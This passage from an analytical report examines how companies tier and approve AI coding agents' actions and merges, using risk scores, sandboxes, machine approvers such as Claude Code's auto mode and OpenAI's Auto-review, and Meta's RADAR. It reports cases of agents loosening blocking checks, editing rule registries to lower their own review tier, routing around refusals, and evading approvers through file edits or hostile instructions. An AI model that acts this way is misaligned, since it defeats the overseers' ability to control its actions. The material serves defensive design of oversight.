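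In the earlier illustration from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of the harmful ones. If 100,000 changes include 100 that cause incidents, the incident rate is 0.6% for flagged changes (60 in 10,000) and about 0.044% for the rest (40 in 90,000). A flagged change is therefore more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But the average rate is only 0.1%, a little over twice the unflagged rate, so unflagged changes are safe mostly because nearly all changes are safe.

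The measured performance, 42.3%, is lower than in the illustration. At that level, 0.42% of flagged changes and 0.064% of unflagged changes would cause an incident, so a flagged change would be between six and seven times as likely to cause one.

A graduated scheme depends more on the low-risk end of the scale, where changes go through unread. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the riskier half of changes included 88.5% of those that caused incidents, which leaves 11.5% in the safer half. With the same assumed 100 incidents, a P50 threshold on its own would let through 50,000 changes, of which 11 or 12 would cause an incident. Skipping review of those changes is worthwhile if human reviewers would have missed most of the 12 anyway, but not if a single incident could ruin the company.

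A percentile cut-off fixes the share of changes that qualify, however risky they are. If agents began to write riskier code overall, the safer half would still qualify under P50. A company can instead calculate a cut-off score from several months of past changes and keep it fixed, as Mockus and colleagues describe. If risk scores then rose, fewer changes would qualify and people would have more to read. A fixed cut-off is safer for granting autonomy because the extra reading would alert people that something had changed.

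Meta also uses the risk score to add review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. In one group, the system assigned an extra expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the change without that reviewer's approval, though they could bypass the warning by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%. That is little extra reviewing time if the changes became safer, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

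### How rules and scores fail

A registry can go out of date as code changes. If a team moves the code that prices loans into a new service and nobody adds the service to the registry, rule 1 will miss it. The confidence check won't help, because nothing looks uncertain. Kang acknowledges both stale registries and values that are wrong despite high confidence, and proposes a quarterly review of the registry, but agents now change code so quickly that a lot can go out of date in a quarter.

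Errors in some lists can also leave files less protected. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how a repository can require approval from the people responsible for particular files. GitHub skips any line in the list that has a syntax error. If a line names somebody who doesn't exist or lacks sufficient access, the files get no owner from it, and if the list exceeds 3 MB, GitHub doesn't load it. Anyone with write access can approve a change to a file without an owner, so an employee's departure can remove a safeguard without anybody deciding to. Putting files without an owner in the strictest tier would be safer.

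Scores work less well for rare events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for Amazon's Prime Video. It uses the properties of each change but not the author's history, so that it would also work on new projects. It caught 79% of risky changes, and 93% of its flags were correct. In that test, 5% of the changes were risky. If only one change in a thousand caused an incident, and the classifier's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one flag in five would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, caught nearly as many risky changes when prompted with a few examples, but only 16% of its flags were correct. Newer models may do better.

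A score is also trained only on harm that somebody recorded. If a credit rule wrongly rejects a few applicants, nobody may record it as an incident, and it would then be absent from the training data. Recorded harm also arrives late, because in a live system it takes time to find out whether a change was faulty, and the mix of changes keeps shifting in the meantime (*KG-Commit*, 2026).

New kinds of change are a problem for both methods, because a rule may have no category for them and the model behind a score has not been trained on them. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) names configuration changes, which alter a system's settings, as another large source of incidents, and Meta has had to build separate models for them. Agent-written changes may be another new kind. *Agent or Human?* (2026) finds that the typical message Claude Code attaches to a set of edits is 73 words long, compared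 with 10 words for people working in the same repositories. The differences in the code were smaller. A model trained on short human descriptions could rate the risk of changes with long descriptions too high or too low.

Some clues to risk may also become less reliable when an agent writes the change. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with longer test plans carried less risk, and Meta's review tool prompts authors with very short plans to write fuller ones. A person who writes a long test plan has probably thought about testing, but an agent can easily produce one whether or not the tests are any good.

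One advantage of rules is that people can read them. An engineer can see why the credit threshold is in tier 1 and dispute it, but a score of 0.8 comes with no explanation. Liu and colleagues tried to address this by highlighting the parts of a change that the model weighted most heavily. The top two blocks covered the lines that had caused the outage 53.85% of the time, and reviewers had to read about a quarter of the changed lines. This narrows the search, but almost half the time, a reviewer who read only the highlights would miss lines that caused the outage.

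Rules address severity and scores estimate likelihood, so it makes sense to use both and again take the stricter result. A high score can move an apparently routine change into a stricter tier, but a low score shouldn't move a change to credit approval out of tier 1, because even an unlikely mistake there is serious. Meta's system partly works this way. Adams and colleagues describe fixed exclusions that apply however low the score is, including code that falls under US financial-reporting law and any runbook with "test" in its name. The runbook rule is crude, but it stops agents from changing the company's tests without human review.

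### Protecting the rules themselves

An agent that can edit the rules can choose its own tier. It could do this without bad intent, since loosening a check that blocks its task is one way to finish. Kang's algorithm would allow this in some cases. An edit to the registry is internal, easy to reverse, and involves no customer's personal data, so it gets tier 3 unless the registry is itself listed as strategic or the dependency graph links it to something that is. An agent could then remove credit approval from the registry in one automatic change and rewrite the credit rules in the next, with no human approval before either.

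The first protection is to judge each change by the rules that applied before it. GitHub reads the list of code owners from the branch a change would merge into, so a change can't remove its own reviewers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the same precaution in Anthropic's automated review service, which never takes its instructions from the change under review.

This protects only against a change that rewrites the rules for itself. Once merged, the new rules apply to every later change, so a person must approve any edit to the rules. GitHub also recommends assigning an owner to the list of owners. The same protection should cover everything else that affects a tier: the registry, the dependency graph, the thresholds, the automated tests, the agents' permission settings and the data that trains the score.

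Permissions are easy to overlook because they accumulate through daily use. When a user adds a command to Codex's list of allowed commands, Codex saves the rule for future sessions. It can also propose rules, which OpenAI tells users to check carefully. A rule covers every command that starts with the same words, so permission for one harmless upload could extend to uploads that go straight into production. Administrators can separately set restrictive rules, which a user's permission doesn't override because Codex applies the strictest result.

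The person who approves an edit to the rules also needs to see its effect. Changing one folder name in a list looks trivial, but it may move thousands of future changes to a lighter tier. A company can run the old and new rules on last month's changes and show the approver which ones would have moved to a different tier.

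## Deciding who approves actions while the agent works

An agent can erase a database long before anyone sees a finished change, so a tier needs a rule for single actions as well as for merges. A company has four main options, from the most human involvement to the least:

- The agent asks a person before every action that could change something.
- The agent works freely inside a sandbox and asks a person when it needs to go outside it.
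- A machine approver answers the agent's requests in place of a person.
- The agent acts without anyone's approval.

### A prompt for every action

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The contrast with plans suggests carelessness more strongly, although a user who rejects a plan may only want to improve it. In Claude Code, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. Plans also give people more to judge than commands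 do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line.

A one-line approval prompt can leave out much of what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people don't file reports when a prompt works.

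Users who tire of approval prompts often switch them off, so for many users the realistic alternative to a machine approver is no approver. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

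### How well people catch a dangerous command

To test human approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

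Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, Claude Code's machine approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 943. The testers were also less likely to block the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%), so they added little protection when it failed.

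Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more prompts they see. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about five in six planted commands even early in a session.

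These numbers may not apply directly to working engineers. Anthropic ran the study on its own product shortly before making auto mode the default. The testers had no code or customers to protect, and someone responsible for a live database may read more carefully. The test was also narrow, with one obvious danger per session, while many real cases depend on whether the user wanted the action. Blocking 89% of dangerous commands is impressive only if the approver also allows harmless ones, which the experiment didn't measure. Even so, engineers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match auto mode on these commands.

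Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions.

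A simulation study from outside the company provides similar evidence about people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users write in advance. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarise that 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and that the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

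### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" when faced with a series of similar requests.

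These answers are self-reported. 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but Anthropic's testers might have said the same before approving the planted command. The respondents were also volunteers, whom the researchers found partly through professional contacts and social media.

Respondents reported examining riskier requests more closely. Some 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look harder at unexpected requests. Many also had absolute limits: 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, 56% would never grant full administrative control of a machine, and 23% would never let an agent delete files. A company can turn limits like these into fixed rules, which still work when the person approving actions is tired.

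A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Someone who refuses access to a password file may be happy for the agent to finish the task without the password, or may want it to stop any work that needs one.

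### A sandbox with prompts at its edge

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary by limiting the damage an action can do. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It asks for approval before going beyond these limits. Sandboxing Claude Code reduced prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

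OpenAI (2026) describes the stricter arrangement it uses for its own staff. Codex can reach expected network addresses, can't reach certain blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set requirements that users can't override. The company also keeps logs of requests, approvals and results, so its security team can find out later what an agent was trying to do.

Network limits of this kind might have saved the PocketOS database if the agent had needed approval to contact Railway, where it sent its delete command. But a company that deploys through Railway every day would probably have put Railway's address on the expected list, so the command would have gone through without approval. A sandbox controls which addresses an agent can reach, and often can't distinguish harmful requests to a permitted address from legitimate ones.

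Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If engineers keep getting prompts for the same harmless action, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the boundary, for instance by adding a specific folder or allowing one exact command. A broad rule such as "allow anything in Python" would remove the prompts but also most of the protection.

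### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode hands most of the remaining decisions to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action. In outline, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends rules that are broad enough to let any program run.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to certain protected files, including the agent's own settings, go to the classifier.
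3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. Anything it allows goes ahead.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason. Its instructions are to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
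6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Claude Code has a separate procedure for deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. In the terminal, if the user doesn't respond within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion, so an unattended agent can continue with other work.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because files and web pages may contain hostile text. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreach. But without results, the classifier may not have enough information to determine what an action affects. If the agent tries to cancel "job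 abc123", for example, the classifier can't look up who owns it.

Anthropic has since restored some of this context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Before code is sent somewhere, it also checks whether the destination is public or private.

The actions blocked by default include production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and merging a change that no human has approved. A user can override many of these rules, but only by naming the specific action. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and can lose the message that set the limit, so a written deny rule is safer for anything important.

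Step 6 has two weaknesses. It returns the agent's most contentious actions to a person who, according to Anthropic's figures, approves nearly everything. And when no user is present, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the run reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so it can keep trying other approaches.

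### Auto mode's error rates

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, adding the second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the false-alarm rate fell from 8.5% with the first stage alone to 0.4% with both, or from about 850 unnecessary blocks to 40. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

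The 17% rate represents nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping approval, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

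The newer results come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in the tester study. Machine approvers can also be misled into allowing actions they should block. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested this with artificial attacks. Auto mode's miss rate in those tests fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

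From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscription plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, and Anthropic stopped charging those users for the classifier. Newer versions start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every subscription plan, although administrators can switch it off. When a user approves the agent's plan for a task, the usual first option now also starts auto mode, so that plan may be the only thing a person approves before the agent finishes. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

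### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, applies only when Codex needs to act outside its sandbox. Codex then sends a request to a second agent, which approves or denies it. Auto-review does not change the sandbox itself.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. These figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

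The reviewing agent gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. It receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant actions with their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run checks that change nothing, though it rarely does. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current stretch of work. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes through Auto-review again, and some denials stand even if the user approves the action.

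In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It denied 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions in the three main categories of attack, and 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. OpenAI considers many of the extra misses too minor to block. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because users approve some requests that they shouldn't.

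Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by making 720 attempts to hijack each model with hostile instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no approver at all, so auto mode explains little of their resistance. The rate for Codex was 19% with neither its sandbox nor Auto-review, which suggests that OpenAI's safeguards made a larger difference to a more vulnerable model. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

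Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review could be misled, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide guarantees. Auto-review also isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check anything.

### Why an outside test found an 81% miss rate

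Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately unclear limits. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Items it was allowed to touch sat beside similar ones it wasn't. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 142 affected a forbidden item, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81%.

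Part of the gap comes from file edits. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Fifty-one of these edits affected forbidden items. Sometimes the usual command was missing, so the agent edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Anthropic skips these edits because people can review them through version control, but review is a weak safeguard if saving the file changes a live system before anyone looks. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

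Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain most of the remainder in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. The approvers allowed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had found. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only that user's files, but the request doesn't mention this.

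Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted owner, environment and part of the system. On the same actions, miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code, and false alarms fell to 3% or less. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they made no forbidden attempts in 384 runs. Claude Code left everything in the correct state in 94% of its runs, up from 25%.

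| Test of Claude Code | What the approver had to catch | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August | One obvious danger in each of 1,053 sessions | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Changes to forbidden items, including unchecked file edits | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | The same, counting only actions the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |
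| Yang and colleagues, November | Forbidden actions in the same tasks, with newer models | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | The same actions, with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The figures are compatible because Anthropic's tests mostly measure whether auto mode recognises a danger, while the outside tests measure whether it can work out limits that nobody has stated. The outside tests are still fair, because the tasks that Ji and colleagues set are close to examples on Anthropic's own list of actions that auto mode should block. That list includes deleting branches after a vague request to clean up, and cancelling a job that the agent picked because its name looked similar.

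The newer Claude Code result rests on only 24 forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues ran its classifier on all 24 three times with the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its decision on the same action can change between runs. The 8% is also a best case, because the added sentences came from the answer key and were complete, while a busy user would leave things out.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. A stronger model in Codex missed slightly more than the original.

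In a common test with nine models, stating the limits cut the overall miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of earlier actions cut it further to 2%. The second drop is evidence against Anthropic's decision to withhold those results. However, Anthropic withholds them because they could contain hostile text, and the test didn't include any.

In one run with the limits stated, Codex's approver classified 30 medium-risk actions as not authorised by the user but allowed 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the harm was small or reversible. It blocked all 46 unauthorised actions that it rated high-risk. A company that wants its limits to hold regardless of how the approver rates the risk should put them in fixed rules.

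### Matching the approver to the tier

Letting an agent run without approval is reasonable when it can't access anything valuable. Anthropic advises using Claude Code's bypass mode, which skips approval prompts, only in isolated environments, such as a disposable virtual machine without internet access. For unattended work on something more valuable, Claude Code has another mode that refuses every action that would otherwise require approval. The agent can then do only what someone has allowed in advance, and it never waits for an answer.

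For most work on production code, a sandbox with an automated approver for actions that reach outside it is a better default than asking a person to approve every action. The person can then focus on setting limits before the work starts. For the online shop's backfill, the engineer could write, "Fill in only empty time zones, and only in the test database." The sandbox should also withhold the live database's password, because the agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

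A person should still approve the few actions that are consequential and hard to undo, such as running the backfill on live data. Claude Code can require a prompt for specific commands even in auto mode. Showing fewer prompts should help, but Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even when the testers were fresh, so each prompt also has to contain useful information. For the backfill, the prompt could name the database, give the number of rows that will change, show a sample, and indicate whether the shop can restore the old values. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it.

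A trial run can supply some of this information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests CAPER, an approver that considers a command's consequences as well as its text. The test system rolls back any command the approver blocks. In the Prisma case, a trial on a copy of the database would have shown a command emptying 22 tables that it seemed only to compare. The trial has to run on a copy because a rollback cannot recall a message that has already reached a customer or another company's system.

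## Deciding who approves the merge and the release

When an agent opens a change, a person or an automated system has to decide whether to merge it into the shared code. Several companies now let an automated system approve routine changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of changes in the customer-service company's two main codebases, and that over 19% of changes merge with automatic approval and no human reviewer. Meta has published one of the fullest accounts of such a system.

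### How a change passes through Meta's RADAR

Meta calls its system RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues describe it as a funnel. A change must pass every stage to merge without a human reviewer, and a failure at any stage sends it to a person. A change that an agent wrote from a runbook, or preset prompt, goes through these stages:

1. RADAR identifies the source of the change: a person, or a particular kind of automation.
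2. It checks eligibility. The runbook needs a clean recent record, must be under its daily cap and must not be on a list of banned runbooks. Some code is off limits, including open-source code and anything that already requires extra reviewers.
3. It compares the change's Diff Risk Score, the estimated chance of a production incident, with the threshold for that source.
4. A language model reads the code and accepts or rejects it.
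5. Automated checks that follow fixed rules must pass.
6. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it, and then merges.

The model in stage 4 accepts a change only if every edit falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing dead code, adding logging or tests, or correcting formatting. The model must also rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, but Adams and colleagues don't report how often a rating of 8 turns out to be right. Any sign of risk, such as a bug, a security hole or a large structural change, disqualifies the whole change. Adams and colleagues also write that the model can accept changes to what a program does if it finds them correct and low in risk, so the rule may be looser in practice than the list of safe categories suggests.

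Other sources follow different paths:

| | Fixed code transformation | Agent runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Meta vet in advance? | The transformation itself | The runbook and its record | The author's role and experience |
| Which changes have a low enough risk score? | No score needed | The safest 20%, or 50% for approved runbooks | The safest 5% by default |
| Does a model read each change? | No | Yes | Yes |
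| Is there a daily cap? | No | Yes | No |
| When does a person review a change that passes? | Never | Never, unless someone steps in during the delay | After the merge, or never if it passes stricter criteria |

A fixed transformation is a program that makes the same mechanical edit wherever it applies, such as replacing an old function with its successor. People approve the program once and don't need to read its output. This is reasonable because the program's behaviour is fully specified, although a mistake in it would repeat in every file it touches. If a language model generates the edits instead, each change needs its own risk score and model review.

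Meta holds its engineers to a stricter threshold than its agents. This is reasonable because a runbook repeats one narrow job, while an engineer's next change could be anything. Engineers can also decline the automatic route and wait for a colleague. Each organisation within Meta sets its own thresholds, and one has relaxed the threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score hardly affects approval, which depends mostly on the language model's verdict.

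### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and at its peak it reviewed 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that reviewed changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. A company can evidently merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way with few recorded incidents.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so the comparison doesn't show that machine review is as good as human review. In the earlier test of Meta's risk model, the half of changes rated safer included only 11.5% of those that caused incidents. Its incident rate was therefore about an eighth of the riskier half's (11.5 ÷ 88.5 ≈ 0.13), and most of that gap would probably remain if the same people reviewed both halves. RADAR widens the gap by excluding sensitive code and favouring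 routine work such as deleting dead code. The published results include no human-reviewed group of equal risk. To compare the reviewers, Meta would have to send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to people.

Meta's more direct evidence is that its experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is reassuring about incidents, but it is the company's own judgement and excludes faults that never became serious enough to count as incidents.

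Meta's rates may also be too low, because it divides reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those may have merged later after human review, and others may never have merged. If every revert and incident came from the changes that RADAR did merge, the true rates would be 1.6 times as high. They would still be good, at a little over half the revert rate of other changes and about one thirty-first of their incident rate.

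It is also unclear how much the totals reveal about agents, because the results aren't broken down by source. Much of RADAR's traffic probably came from fixed transformations and human authors. At the time of the study, runbooks were producing only about 3,000 merged changes a week, while RADAR can review 25,000 in a day.

Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but they give no approval rate for the old threshold, and their revert and incident figures cover the whole rollout. Other parts of the system may also have changed in the same period. The conclusion could well be right, but readers can't check it without separate approval, revert and incident figures for each threshold.

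The paper's claim that RADAR cuts the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be true as written, since a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. The median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. RADAR doesn't account for all of these differences, because simple changes would tend to close faster under any reviewer.

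### The Claude Code team's flow

Meta sends only qualifying changes through its automatic route. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, every change gets the machine review, and the level of risk determines how many people also review it. According to Wang, required tests run once a change is open, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, then other agents vote on each finding, and only those that pass reach the author. A separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from the bug or security review also block the merge.

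A classifier then reads the change and decides whether it needs zero, one or two human approvers. Some parts of the code always need a person. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software blogger paddo (2026) lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automated tests. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

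According to paddo, one of the team's changes went through more than 50 rounds of automated review and repair overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A cap makes sense because each repair may introduce new faults, and a change that still fails after several repairs may have the wrong design.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. With twice as many changes and a 40% lower share, it would merge 2,000 in September and revert 3%, or 60. The average change would be safer, but the team would have 20% more reverts to deal with. Because both of the team's figures are "more than", the actual number of reverts could have risen further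 or fallen. If merges exactly double, the reverted share has to halve to keep the number of reverts steady.

The share of changes reverted matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the next change, while the number of reverts affects the engineer on duty and the customers. Neither figure isolates the effect of the review flow, because the agents' models may have improved over the summer, and splitting work into smaller changes could lower the share without making the software any safer. Both figures may also miss faults that the team handled by turning off a feature's flag. Most importantly for a graduated scheme, the figures combine all the tiers, so they don't show how the changes that nobody read turned out.

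### From comments to approvals

Anthropic's position on machine approval changed quickly. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced the company's review service in March and said, "It won't approve PRs — that's still a human call". The service only left comments. Inside Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines.

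Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it. The jump in comments suggests that many changes had only been skimmed before, but it doesn't measure how many faults still got through. In one case, the service flagged a routine-looking one-line edit that would have broken authentication in a production service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

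By October the Claude Code team had a tier with no human approver. On 23 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) offered customers something similar. Claude Approvals, one part of Claude Ship, can approve a change where the customer's policy allows it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) had already announced on 1 September that an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, can count towards the number of approvals a change needs. The option is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers. If someone edits the change after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses.

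With Claude Approvals, a team writes rules that set how many people must approve changes to particular files (the number of "seats"). A rule can also depend on facts such as the size of the change, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. If several rules match, the strictest applies. A team can start in "observe mode", which shows the tool's decisions without enforcing them.

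Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation warns that a change can merge without anyone but its author looking at it, in several ways. The author can count as one of the people a rule requires, so a rule that requires one person may not add a second reader. If a rule requires no people, a change written by an automated account can merge without anyone seeing it. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change. The approval check blocks merges only if the team has set GitHub to require it. A team should therefore test its policy on a few deliberately bad changes before relying on it.

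Companies that have adopted machine approval report good results, but from small numbers of changes. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes, and that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. The time saving is much easier to establish than the safety, because 500 changes could be free of incidents by chance. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident on average, 500 changes would cause none about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Even at a rate of one in 200, they would cause none about 8% of the time.

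### Keeping the author and the approver apart

The usual rule is that nobody approves their own change. A second reader may notice what the author overlooked, and the rule also prevents one careless or dishonest person, or an intruder with a stolen account, from changing production alone. Automation can undermine this rule. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop authors from using its automation service to give their own changes the required approval. It still allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

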